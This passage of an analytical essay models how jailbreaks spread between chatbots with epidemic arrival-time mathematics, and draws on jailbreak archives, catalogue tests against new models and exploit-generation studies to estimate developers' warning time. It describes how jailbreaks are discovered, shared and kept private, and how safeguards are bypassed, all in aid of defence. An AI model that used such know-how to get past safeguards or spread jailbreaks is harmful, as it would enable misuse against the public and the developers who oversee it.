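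A mixture like this changes the forecast for a jailbreak. If half of all techniques have a ν of 0.2 and nobody ever rediscovers the other half, the average is still 0.1, but the chance of no independent find within 9.4 days is 58 percent, compared with 39 percent if every technique had a ν of 0.1. If ν instead changes over time for a single technique, νt is replaced by the area under the curve of ν up to time t. This is simpler than a changing sharing rate because the searchers don't recruit one another.

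### The same flaw on the same day

At the rates measured in 2017, a developer could have ignored independent discovery in a ten-day forecast with little harm. AI tools have since made the search for software flaws much faster.

By April 2026, the Linux kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. These figures come from Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the list and is quoted in Willison (2026). He said the list was also getting duplicates every day, which had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and blamed researchers running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

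In response, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such flaws at once, "often on the same day". The finder should still withhold the code that triggers it.

In April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let shoppers pay nothing at an online store, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Ten further finds in 42 days is a rough rate of about 0.24 per day, some 600 times the rate implied by RAND's average lifetime. This flaw was easy to exploit, and Anand wrote about it because so many people had found it, so the rate for a typical flaw must be lower. The count also leaves out anyone who found the flaw and didn't report it.

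More searching would produce more duplicates even without better tools. Tarreau's figures imply about twenty times as many reports as before. If those reports all drew on the same pool of flaws, and people searched the same way as before, they would find each flaw about twenty times as often. Shared tools raise that rate further for some flaws, because many people using them look in the same places.

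### Hints and patches

Someone can also hear that a flaw exists and work out the rest, which falls between copying a technique and discovering it. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security*, describes what happened to Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. About ten minutes after a fix was posted online for discussion, his website began receiving requests that probed for the flaw. Such probes used to take a few days to arrive. He also found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, cites the same experiment as evidence that a rumour can now be enough to find a flaw.

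A published fix is a much better hint, since comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could use such fixes. They gave each model 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, together with versions of the engine from before and after each fix, but no internet access. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. The median fix had been public for 19 days before Firefox users received it.

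They then tried 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. The model produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for an average of about $2,000 each. Attacking real targets would take more work, and the Firefox tests used the engine without the rest of the browser. The results measure how quickly a model can get from a fix to an exploit, so they don't directly measure how often two people find the same unknown flaw.

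In the arrival model, the source of a hint determines which rate it changes. If carriers drop hints in conversation, the number of hints grows with the number of carriers, and the resulting discoveries can be counted in the crossing rate c. If the hint is the developer's own announcement, it raises ν for everyone at once. For example, if ν is 0.01 until the developer describes the technique publicly on day 4, and 0.5 after that, the chance that nobody finds it independently by day 9.4 is 6 percent. Had ν stayed at 0.01, the chance would be 91 percent.

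### Why jailbreaks are different

Software has a patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when people install it. A chatbot usually runs on its developer's own servers, so a new filter can protect all its users at once, and the developer doesn't have to publish how the filter works. The exploits in Anthropic's study therefore have no close counterpart on such a chatbot. The comparison is better for models that people download and run themselves, since old copies remain in use, and for rival chatbots that share the weakness and haven't fixed it.

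It is also harder to tell whether two people have found the same jailbreak than the same software flaw. Two reports of a software flaw usually lead to the same lines of code, and one fix settles both. But two prompts that look nothing alike may unlock the same dangerous help, and a filter that stops one may miss the other. ν can therefore mean the rate at which people rediscover one particular technique, which a developer needs to estimate how long a particular filter rule will be useful. It can also mean the rate at which people find any technique with the same effect, which may be high even when the first rate is tiny. A developer needs this second rate to estimate when dangerous help will become available.

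The people searching also differ. Finding a serious browser flaw has usually taken training, but anyone with a chatbot account can try to get round a refusal, and about a quarter of the regular users in the British survey mentioned earlier had tried. Most of them give up after a few rewordings. With so many people making brief attempts, ν could be high for an easy jailbreak and close to zero for a hard one, a wider range than between Chrome and Android.

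### What expert search times can show

Strong safeguards should lower ν, and the UK's AI Security Institute has some evidence of how much harder they make jailbreaks to find. In his December 2025 talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second. The time also varied by domain, with one model taking about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in particular safeguards, such as separate filters, rather than to the models becoming more intelligent.

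Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes. If the same number of people searched equally hard and each took 42 times as long, a ν of 0.1 for the first model would become 0.0024 for the second, and the chance of no independent discovery within 9.4 days would rise from 39 percent to 98 percent. But the 10-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew, so the ratio compares reusing a known attack with inventing a new one, and probably overstates how much the safeguards slowed discovery.

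Seven hours per jailbreak, or 3.4 per day, is the rate for specialists who have attacked models full-time for two years, not for the public. The public rate depends on how many people search, how skilled they are and how long they persist. Better safeguards may change all three, because some amateurs will give up and others will want to be the first to succeed. Expert times are more useful for ranking models and domains. Based on these times, a developer should probably estimate ν separately for biological misuse and for milder content, even on the same chatbot.

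These rates will also change as attackers improve. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress, and has still broken every model it has tested.

People can also use an AI model to search for jailbreaks. The model writes candidates, tries them on the target and revises the ones that come closest. This could raise ν by letting one person make thousands of attempts, and it could make finds cluster. If many people run the same program against the same chatbot, they may all succeed on the day somebody releases a better version of the program. The factor e^(−νt) with a constant ν would then be too pessimistic before the release and too optimistic after it. The daily duplicates on the Linux list are a warning, but they concern software flaws and don't give a rate for jailbreaks.

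### Techniques that work on launch day

A new model can be vulnerable to old techniques. Examples include the public attack in Davies's 10-minute test and the DeepSeek jailbreak that worked unchanged on the next version. Such a technique's arrival time, counted from the model's launch, is effectively zero, because people who already know it only have to try it.

0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, runs its whole catalogue of known techniques against each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of these techniques worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN finished testing.

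0DIN also sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, and Hall's article promotes it, so the company gains if readers worry about old jailbreaks. The steep fall is harder to explain as advertising. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the severity of the eleven jailbreaks, so readers can't convert the counts into success rates. The counts are also consistent with the leaderboard testers finding no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, since a jailbreak that unblocks one narrow request could count towards the eleven.

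To add carry-over to the model, suppose an old technique has probability w of working on a new AI system and somebody tries it at once. The survival function then starts at 1 − w instead of 1. With many old techniques, even a small w can make it likely that at least one works. If a catalogue holds 500 techniques, each with an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works on launch day is 99 percent. If each has only a 0.1 percent chance, the figure is still 39 percent. Related techniques tend to succeed or fail together, so a launch with no working jailbreak is somewhat more likely than these figures suggest.

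A developer doesn't have to forecast this kind of arrival, because the old techniques already exist. The developer can test the new model against the catalogue before launch and fix the weaknesses it finds. This testing misses old techniques that aren't in the catalogue, including any that their owners have kept private while waiting for the new model.

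## What past epidemics and jailbreak archives show

Almost all the rates used so far are illustrative. The model can be tested against past epidemics, because health authorities recorded when each disease reached each country. Archives of shared jailbreaks also contain dates, from which the actual rates could in principle be estimated.

### From simulated epidemics to real ones

Jamieson-Lane and Blasius first tested their equation on epidemics simulated one person at a time. In one artificial network, infection rates differed between places by a factor of about 400 and travel rates by a factor of 10,000. The predicted survival curves still closely matched the results of 25,000 simulations. This confirms the mathematics, but it isn't evidence that real people follow the model's rules, because the simulated people were programmed to follow them.

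The predictions were less accurate when local populations were tiny. In simulations with about 18 people in each place, the disease often ran short of people to infect there before it spread to the next. Many private chat groups are probably about that size.

They tested the model on two real outbreaks, SARS in 2003 and H1N1 influenza in 2009. They had passenger totals for each route but not the chance that a given person flies it on a given day, so they estimated that chance by multiplying the route's share of the airport's passengers by a single guess at how often people fly. They also chose growth and travel rates to fit the data, which a forecaster can't do in the middle of an outbreak. Even so, the model explained only about 55 percent of the variation in arrival times for H1N1 and less than 30 percent for SARS. (Their conclusion rounds these figures to 50 and 20 percent.) Effective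 distance did slightly worse.

Predictions that explain 55 percent of the variation have a typical error a third smaller than guessing the average date for every country. At 20 percent, the error is only about a tenth smaller, so the SARS predictions were hardly better than that guess.

The predictions for South Korea were among the least accurate. Both methods predicted that SARS would get there early and reach the United States slightly later. SARS reached the United States 54 days after the first reports in China, but took 160 days to reach South Korea. Luck is unlikely to explain this gap. If cases had doubled only once a week and the two countries had been equally exposed, the earlier formula for the time between two arrivals gives a gap of more than 106 days about once in 18,000 outbreaks. Errors in the flight data are also an unlikely explanation, because Jamieson-Lane and Blasius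 calculate that the share of travellers going to South Korea would have to be about a hundred times smaller than their data showed.

They also couldn't reproduce the much closer fit that Brockmann and Helbing had reported for effective distance, although Brockmann supplied the data. They don't know whether their implementation, the data or something else explains the difference. Since their predictions hardly changed when they altered the flight network at random, they suspect that the model leaves out something important. For example, it ignores travellers' tendency to return home. It also keeps growth constant, although growth slows when governments respond. The recorded dates may be wrong too, since a country's first reported case can come well after its first actual case.

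Late reporting and changing growth would distort a jailbreak forecast in the same way. The forecast would also lack data on crossing rates as good as airline data, so it would probably do no better than the H1N1 forecasts.

### The 2023 archive

Shen and colleagues compiled the most detailed record of jailbreak sharing to date, with 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources, ending in December 2023. In October 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* still cited this record for the kinds of jailbreak that people share on Reddit and Discord. The models and many of the habits in the record are now out of date, so it is best treated as a historical source.

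The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632, or 79 percent, shared only one. Another 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine jailbreaks each. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The model gives every carrier the same crossing rate, but a few people like this may account for most crossings between platforms. If so, when a technique reaches another platform depends heavily on when one of them hears about it.

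These figures count the jailbreaks each account posted, not the readers recruited through each post, so they don't measure the sharing rate, α. Readers who used a jailbreak without posting it don't appear in the data.

To follow individual techniques, Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. They measured similarity by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one prompt into another, and linked any two prompts with a similarity above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these small families came from an average of two accounts on two sources over 42 days. Larger families came from an average of 24 accounts on seven sources over 208 days.

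A branching process would produce many small families of prompts and a few large ones even if every prompt worked equally well. Family sizes alone therefore can't show whether the large families spread because their prompts worked better, as Shen and colleagues plausibly suggest, or by chance.

Jailbreak families generally appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The oldest large family, built around the original "Do Anything Now" prompt, appeared on one Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Users of another family, which the researchers named Anarchy, had asked one another to keep it off public platforms, and it took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

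The 23-day average seems to come from very few cases. Shen and colleagues traced the eleven largest families in detail, and two of those appeared on only one website. If the average covers the other nine, Anarchy alone accounts for 12 of the 23 days, and the remaining eight families averaged about 12 days.

The usual order also changed during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62 percent of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75 percent, and some new families started there. A developer who used the early lags to forecast when jailbreaks would reach websites would have been wrong about those families within months.

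These lags are all between venues. The archive has much less data on spread between AI services, because about 90 percent of the jailbreaks on FlowGPT, the largest website in it, were for GPT-3.5. But the most effective prompts also worked on other services, succeeding in at least 91 percent of attempts on each of four models from other developers. In 2023, the crossing rate between services may therefore have depended more on which chatbots people cared about than on whether the technique would work.

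### Newer records

*JailbreaksOverTime* uses votes to track popularity. Its main source is JailbreakChat, a website where users voted jailbreaks up or down, and it takes the vote totals for 76 jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of the site between February and December 2023. Because the paper was written to test jailbreak detectors, it treats the day a jailbreak had the most votes as the day it appeared, and discards the earlier votes. Those votes would show the jailbreak's growth in popularity, which might stand in for growth in its number of carriers.

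The paper then simulates which jailbreaks people used each day, drawing ten a day according to their votes. The resulting 3,000 dated examples are therefore not observations of use. Someone could instead fit growth rates to the original votes in the archived copies, which are on average 1.6 days apart. However, the site listed jailbreaks in order of votes, so those with the most votes were also the easiest to find, and part of any growth would come from their position on the page.

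*JailbreaksOverTime* also relabelled the prompts marked as jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' dataset, and kept only about a third of them. Many of the rejected prompts were long role-play stories from FlowGPT, written to obtain one kind of explicit content and useless for anything else. Shen and colleagues had relied on users' own tags and checked a sample by hand, with near-perfect agreement between the checkers. The labels differ mainly because *JailbreaksOverTime* counted only universal jailbreaks. This stricter definition is better for tracking dangerous techniques, and applying it suggests that part of the apparent shift to websites in late 2023 was a rise in role-play.

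Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent collection in *PrompTrend*. They monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub, Twitter and security forums from January to May 2025 and ended up with 198 distinct prompts. Of these, 43 percent came from Discord, 31 percent from Reddit, 18 percent from GitHub, 8 percent from the forums and none from Twitter.

Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to track how prompts spread, but the published data are a single snapshot. A snapshot can't establish their conclusion that jailbreaks take shape on Discord before moving to slower platforms. The paper's diagram of a jailbreak passing from forums to GitHub, Discord, Twitter and finally Reddit is a hypothetical example. Removing near-duplicates cut the collection from 312 prompts to 198, and may have removed evidence of real crossings between platforms. If some of the 114 discarded prompts were copies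 from other platforms, their dates would have been the most useful part of the collection for measuring spread.

Gasmi and colleagues measure how well jailbreaks transfer between models. They reworded or disguised the prompts in 71 ways and tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 12 of the 71 methods succeeded more than 2 percent of the time on models from both companies. Their tests differ too much from those of Shen and colleagues for a direct comparison, but they suggest that by 2025 a technique's arrival on a second service depended on whether it worked there much more than it had earlier.

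The newest record is from cybercrime forums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched a research archive of more than 100 million posts for discussions of AI and followed them from November 2022 to July 2026. Threads about jailbreaks became more common a few months after ChatGPT's release. Up to December 2025, no AI topic they identified had more than 100 new threads in any month. These counts are too low because their software failed to assign a topic to 44 percent of the threads on boards known to be about AI.

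Hughes and colleagues read thousands of the threads and found that early success with jailbreaks had given way to frustration by late 2024. Forum users complained that methods were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to established jailbreaks for models they could run on their own computers, since those models don't change. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major topic, but the methods had become more elaborate. These are the impressions of forum users, and the study gives no arrival times. But if the users are right, a lag of 23 days is now longer than many jailbreaks last.

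Conversation logs would be the most direct evidence of when a jailbreak arrives on an AI service, because arrival is its first successful use there. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* combined six public collections totaling 2.2 million conversations. Only WildChat, which holds about 990,000 of them, has dates over a long enough period to study change. Nobody appears to have searched it for the first use of particular jailbreaks.

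### What the archives leave out

The first date an archive records for a technique is seldom the date someone first shared it. Suppose the number of carriers doubles every three days and an archive records one carrier in ten. The first recorded carrier then appears an average of ln(10)/α, or 10 days, after the discoverer, where α is the growth rate. If the archive covers Reddit this poorly but records everything on websites, a true lag of 23 days from Reddit to websites looks like 13. If it instead records everything on Reddit but only one carrier in ten on websites, and growth is equally fast there, the lag looks like 33. Uneven coverage will even make some techniques seem to have spread in the opposite direction.

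The average lag also leaves out techniques that never spread, because a family has no lag until it appears on a second platform. It is biased towards quick arrivals too, since slower ones may come after the archive has closed. Suppose the true mean is 23 days, with carriers doubling weekly, and researchers follow each technique for 30 days. They will miss 27 percent of the arrivals, and the rest will have an average lag of 16.6 days. Some of Shen and colleagues' sources covered only short periods. JailbreakChat stopped adding prompts after May 2023, and all the prompts from one Discord server date from March and April.

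Private venues are even harder to sample. Shen and colleagues found their six Discord servers through a public directory, and Gasmi and colleagues used only public, English-language venues. None of the 198 prompts that Gasmi and colleagues collected reached the highest of their three risk bands, and they suspect that people keep the most serious techniques private. Hidden venues also distort the routes that an archive shows. If one person takes a jailbreak from a Discord server to a private chat, and another takes it from there to a website, the archive will show a slow, direct crossing from Discord to the website.

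Similar wording doesn't prove that one prompt descends from another. Goel and colleagues could check who followed whom on Twitter, but Shen and colleagues had only each prompt's text and date. Two people may write similar prompts independently, especially if both imitate a famous one. Someone who translates a prompt or rewrites it completely passes on the technique, but a count of character edits will put the new version in a different family. A looser similarity threshold merges families, which gives them earlier first appearances and longer lives, and a stricter one splits them.

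These errors don't cancel out, and a larger archive with the same gaps would repeat them.

### Why an average lag can't supply the rates

Even a perfectly measured mean arrival time would not be enough for a forecast, because it depends on both the sharing rate and the crossing rate, and one number can't determine both. If carriers never lose interest, all the combinations of these rates below have a mean of 23 days.

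| Doubling time | Crossing rate per day | One arrival in twenty comes within | One arrival in twenty takes more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.043 | 1.2 days | 69 days |
| 7 days | 0.0113 | 3.8 days | 47 days |
| 3 days | 0.00114 | 10.6 days | 36 days |
| 1 day | 0.00000008 | 18.8 days | 27 days |

A developer who needs a 95 percent chance of being ready in time would have 10.6 days if carriers double every three days, but only 3.8 if they double every seven. Slower growth leaves less time here because the mean arrival time is held fixed. To keep the same mean with slower growth, each carrier must be more likely to take the technique to another platform, so even one of the first few may do so.

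The difference matters more if, as users of the cybercrime forums say, a jailbreak works for only a week. Its chance of reaching the other platform in that week is 2 percent with three-day doubling and 11 percent with seven-day doubling.

The individual lags would help a researcher estimate both rates. When crossing is rare, their standard deviation is about 1.81/α, so the spread gives α and the mean then gives c. Nine lags would give α to within roughly 30 percent if all nine families had the same rates. They almost certainly didn't, because even with seven-day doubling, a lag of 109 days like Anarchy's should occur only once in about 17,000 techniques. Mixing families with different rates spreads the lags out more, which would lead the researcher to conclude wrongly that growth was slow.

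### Estimating growth from the first shares

The alternative is to measure growth directly while the technique is spreading. When k carriers each share at rate α per day, the average wait until the next share is 1/(αk) days. Multiplying each wait by the number of carriers at the time gives the carrier-days for that share, which average 1/α for any k. The estimate of α is therefore the number of shares divided by the total carrier-days.

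Suppose a developer sees five shares, after successive waits of 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 days. The number of carriers during these waits was 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the total is 2 + 3 + 1.5 + 1.6 + 1 = 9.1 carrier-days. The estimate of α is 5/9.1, or 0.55 per day, so carriers double every 1.3 days.

With n shares, the relative error in the estimate of α is roughly 1/√n, or 45 percent after five shares, 20 percent after 25 and 10 percent after 100. In the example, which has five shares, the 95 percent confidence interval for α runs from 0.18 to 1.13 per day. If the crossing rate is 0.001, the ends of that interval give mean arrival times of 29 days and 6 days, so a forecast from five shares is close to useless.

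Waiting for more shares improves the estimate of α but leaves less time before the jailbreak reaches the other platform. With daily doubling, the 25th share comes after an average of 5.5 days and the 100th after 7.5. The mean arrival time on the other platform is 9.4 days, so an estimate of α accurate to 10 percent is ready only about two days before the average arrival.

The 1/√n rule also assumes that shares are separate events. If 100 people learn a technique from four posts, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 100, so the error is closer to 50 percent than to 10 percent.

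The growth rate r is harder to estimate when carriers lose interest, because the developer must measure the loss rate too. If half of all techniques die out, estimating r with a 10 percent error requires about 600 observed shares instead of 100. The developer also needs the date on which each carrier stopped sharing the jailbreak, which few people announce.

### Missing reports

No developer sees every share. If the chance of seeing one stays constant, the observed count soon grows at the same rate as the true count, so the estimate of α is still sound, but n is now the number of shares observed. A developer who sees one share in ten needs ten times as many real shares for the same accuracy, which means waiting about 3.3 doubling times longer.

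The growth estimate is much worse if the chance of seeing a post changes. Suppose carriers double every three days, and the share of their posts that a developer sees rises steadily from 5 percent to 20 percent over a week because more staff are looking. The observed count then doubles every 1.6 days. Collecting more posts doesn't correct this error, because the developer is measuring the growth of the search along with the growth of the technique. If carriers move to private channels, the developer underestimates growth and the technique seems to be dying out. Late reports have a similar effect, because they always make the most recent days look quiet.

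Researchers can estimate how much an archive misses by comparing it with another compiled independently. If the second archive holds 50 jailbreaks and 15 of them are also in the first, the first probably contains about 30 percent of all jailbreaks in circulation. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a later catch. The method fails for jailbreaks that neither archive could have found, such as those shared only in private chats when both archives cover public forums.

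The crossing rate, c, has to be estimated from earlier techniques, because a technique that hasn't yet reached the other platform has no crossings to count. The estimate is the number of past crossings divided by the total carrier-days. Four crossings give c to within about 50 percent, which is accurate enough for most forecasts. Counting carrier-days is harder, because it requires knowing how many people carried each technique and for how long.

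Estimating all the rates would require a dataset that follows techniques from their first known share, including those that never spread, across several venues over the same period. It would record who learned each technique from whom, when it first worked on each AI service, and when a fix arrived. No single organisation holds all of this, because venues have the posts, including deleted ones, and developers have the logs that show first use.

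Researchers could start with existing data. The archive that Hughes and colleagues used has dated posts going back more than 15 years, and academics can obtain it under licence. *JailbreaksOverTime* reports 54 jailbreaks in a sample of fewer than 20,000 WildChat conversations, so the full WildChat collection probably contains many more. A researcher could pick a few dozen jailbreaks with distinctive wording and find when each first appeared in the archive and in WildChat. This would give individual lags between venues and a working chatbot, which no published study seems to contain.

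## How much warning remains after the technique is noticed

Each new carrier might take the technique to another chatbot, and their posts or requests might also alert the developer to it. Faster spread therefore makes both events happen sooner, and the developer's warning depends on the gap between them.

Developers can notice a technique through several channels. In May 2025 Anthropic listed both rewards for people who report universal jailbreaks and contracts with outside firms that watch public forums and black markets. The detection rate δ is the daily rate per carrier, summed over all such channels. The results below follow from the two-platform model, again with invented rates.

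### Which comes first

Suppose carriers never lose interest. When there are k of them, notice comes at a total rate of δk and crossing at a total rate of ck. The odds are δ to c for any k, so the probability that notice comes first is

δ/(δ + c).

The growth rate doesn't affect the chance that the developer notices first. With δ = 0.01 and c = 0.001 per day, that chance is ten in eleven, whether carriers double every six hours or every month. An argument in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory* (Trapman and Bootsma, 2008) explains why. Slowing the clock in proportion to the number of infected people changes when events happen but not their order.

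The chance of noticing the technique before its first arrival depends on how many platforms the developer cares about. For ten equally accessible chatbots, the combined crossing rate is 0.01, and the chance is only one half.

### How long the gap lasts

The mean time to notice has the same form as the mean arrival time, with δ in place of c. Subtracting one from the other gives the mean gap, which is approximately

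ln(δ/c)/α

when both rates are small compared with α. With daily doubling, the technique arrives after 9.4 days on average and the developer notices after 6.1, so the mean gap is 3.3 days.

To find the chance of at least L days' warning, start with the number of carriers at notice. Until the developer notices or someone crosses, the next event is a share with probability α/(α + δ + c). Otherwise, with probability

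p = (δ + c)/(α + δ + c),

it is notice or a crossing. The number of carriers at that moment is therefore n with probability p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is a geometric distribution. It is the same whichever of the two events happens.

If the developer notices first, each of the n carriers must then fail to bring the technique to the other platform for L days, either directly or through anyone they recruit. The probability of that is S(L)ⁿ. Averaging over n and multiplying by the chance that notice comes first gives

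P(at least L days) = [δ/(δ + c)]·[p·S(L)/(1 − (1 − p)S(L))].

With δ = 0.01 and c = 0.001, the results are:

| Doubling time | Mean gap | Any warning | At least 1 day | At least 3 days | At least 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.8 days | 91% | 38% | 0.2% | below 0.1% |
| 1 day | 3.3 days | 91% | 83% | 55% | 7% |
| 3 days | 9.8 days | 91% | 89% | 83% | 66% |
| 7 days | 22.4 days | 91% | 90% | 88% | 83% |

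Faster growth leaves the developer less warning for two reasons. If the number of carriers doubles every six hours instead of every day, there are more carriers when the technique is noticed (an average of 253, compared with 64), and they then multiply four times as fast.

For small δ and c, the formula shrinks to something a developer can work out on a calculator:

P(at least L days) ≈ δ/(δ + c·e^(αL)).

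It is within about one percentage point of every figure in the table.

The geometric distribution is very wide. With daily doubling, the developer notices the technique when it has three or fewer carriers about one time in twenty, and when it has more than 190 about as often. Trapman and Bootsma proved that the distribution stays geometric when carriers drop out, however long they stay active, as long as they share the technique and attract notice at constant rates. Dropout also makes little difference to the warning. If half of all techniques die out but the expected number of carriers still doubles daily, the chance of three days' warning is still 55 percent among techniques that the developer notices or that arrive.

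Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2020), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, calculated the size at detection for the Alpha variant of the COVID-19 virus in the UK. They assumed that laboratories sequenced about one infection in a hundred, and that seven days passed on average between infection and sampling. In their simulations, the first detection came about 46 days after the first infection, with a standard deviation of 19.5 days. By then the variant had infected 159 people on average, with a standard deviation of 158. The standard deviation is about as large as the mean, as in a geometric distribution.

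The seven-day delay accounts for much of that size. If one infection in a hundred is detected, the first person whose sample reveals the variant is about the 95th infected, and at the variant's growth rate 95 cases become roughly 160 in a week. Leaving a jailbreak report unread has the same effect. With doubling every six hours, a one-day delay in reading the report cuts the chance of a further day's warning from 38 percent to 4 percent. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, which should shorten this kind of delay.

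A developer who can count the carriers when the technique is noticed can estimate the remaining warning more accurately than by using the table. With daily doubling, the chance of at least three more days of warning is 90 percent if there are ten carriers and 15 percent if there are 190.

### What better detection buys

Doubling the detection rate halves the number of carriers when the developer notices the technique, so the developer notices it about one doubling time earlier. Increasing the rate tenfold lets the developer notice about 3.3 doubling times earlier. The figures below assume that the number of carriers doubles daily and that c = 0.001.

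| Detection rate per day | Mean gap | At least 3 days | At least 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 days | 11% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 days | 55% | 7% |
| 0.1 | 6.5 days | 92% | 40% |
| 1 | 8.7 days | 98% | 76% |
| Immediate notice | 9.4 days | 99% | 84% |

The gains shrink towards the bottom because the developer can't notice a technique before somebody discovers it, so the mean gap can't exceed the mean arrival time. Even if the developer notices immediately, 16 percent of techniques arrive within a week.

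A tenfold cut in the crossing rate lengthens the mean gap by about as much as a tenfold gain in detection, and cutting the crossing rate has no such ceiling. The equivalent for diseases is restricting travel, which epidemiologists have studied. In the influenza model of *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, with R = 1.5, cutting travellers from 400 to 100 a day lengthens the median delay from 57 days to 66, and cutting them further to 10 a day lengthens it to 83. The logarithmic rule predicts that if the tenfold cut adds 17 days, the fourfold cut should add about 10, and in the model it adds 9.

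Estimates for real epidemics also show short delays. According to *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread*, even the largest travel restrictions considered would have delayed the arrival of H1N1 influenza from Mexico in 2009 by less than 20 days in every country studied. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimates that a 70 percent fall in cases exported from China produced a median delay of two days to a major COVID-19 epidemic in Japan. Similarly, a developer who makes it ten times harder to carry a jailbreak over from another chatbot should expect to gain days, unless the jailbreak stops working on the developer's chatbot altogether.

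### Why the difference between two averages misleads

With daily doubling and a detection rate of 0.01, a repair that takes three days will be late 45 percent of the time, even though the mean gap is 3.3 days.

The average warning time is correct, but it is the wrong number to plan with because long gaps pull it up, and ten days of warning for one technique don't make up for having none for another. A planner should choose an acceptable risk of being late and use the warning time that corresponds to it. Here the developer has an 80 percent chance of at least 1.3 days of warning and a 90 percent chance of at least 3.6 hours. No amount of warning is 95 percent certain, because one technique in eleven arrives before it is noticed.

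To have a 95 percent chance of three days of warning, the developer would need a detection rate of about 0.19, or 19 times the current rate. No detection rate gives a 95 percent chance of seven days of warning.

Planning by averages is common in epidemiology too. *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026), for example, calculates how many people are infected at the mean time of detection. In the model without loss, this method happens to give exactly the right mean number of carriers at notice, but it doesn't show that the actual number is often a few or a few hundred. Curran-Sebastian and colleagues criticize models that leave out chance for a related reason. Fitting such a model to an outbreak treats random variation as measurement error, so the forecast looks more certain than it is.

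A slow start delays both notice and arrival, so adding back the uncertainty in each date separately is also wrong. Treating the dates as independent would put the chance of arrival before notice at about 17 percent, when it is 9 percent.

### The case for a usable window

The argument that developers can fix a jailbreak before it arrives elsewhere has four premises:

1. The technique spreads gradually, from a few carriers to many.
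2. The developer can estimate the rates of spread in time to use them.
3. The developer notices the technique before it arrives.
4. The repair takes less time than the gap.

The evidence for gradual spread is thin. *JailbreaksOverTime* shows some jailbreaks slowly overtaking others in popularity on one sharing site. But it draws straight lines between the vote counts in archived copies of the site, so an overnight jump would look like steady growth. Large posts are the obvious exception to gradual spread.

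Estimating the rates in time is hard because an accurate growth rate may be ready only a couple of days before the average arrival. The argument doesn't depend on timely estimates if the developer treats every serious technique as urgent, but they matter when the developer has to choose, for example, between releasing a crude filter today and a better one next week.

Whether notice comes first depends on the ratio of δ to c, and an average ratio can be badly misleading. Suppose that half of all techniques have a detection rate of 0.1 and the other half, used by more careful people, have a rate of 0.001. Using the average rate, the developer would expect to notice first 98 percent of the time. The true figure is 75 percent, and the misses are nearly all among the careful users. *Rapid Response* makes a similar point when it argues that monitoring works best if most people who find jailbreaks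 are benevolent and use methods like those of malicious users. (Independent discovery on the second platform lowers the chance further.)

If the developer of one chatbot notices a jailbreak that is about to reach a rival's, the gap has to be long enough to warn the rival as well as to make the repair. Some jailbreaks have no quick repair. Anthropic allows for this in its draft severity framework, where a jailbreak can get a higher rating if it exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. The developer can still restrict access to the model, but this hurts every legitimate user.

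The most developed published argument for a usable window relies on how long attacks take. Clymer and colleagues simulate a model whose safeguards suddenly fail against a universal jailbreak, with no gradual spread. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold, because a novice needs a long time to carry out an attack even with the model's help. They allow the developer one month to respond, a figure they call arbitrary, which leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak.

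This argument is stronger than one based on slow spread because it still works if everybody learns the jailbreak on the same day. Its weak point is the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt attacks, since a widely publicised jailbreak might well attract people who would otherwise not have tried. Clymer and colleagues also accept that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave this as an open problem.

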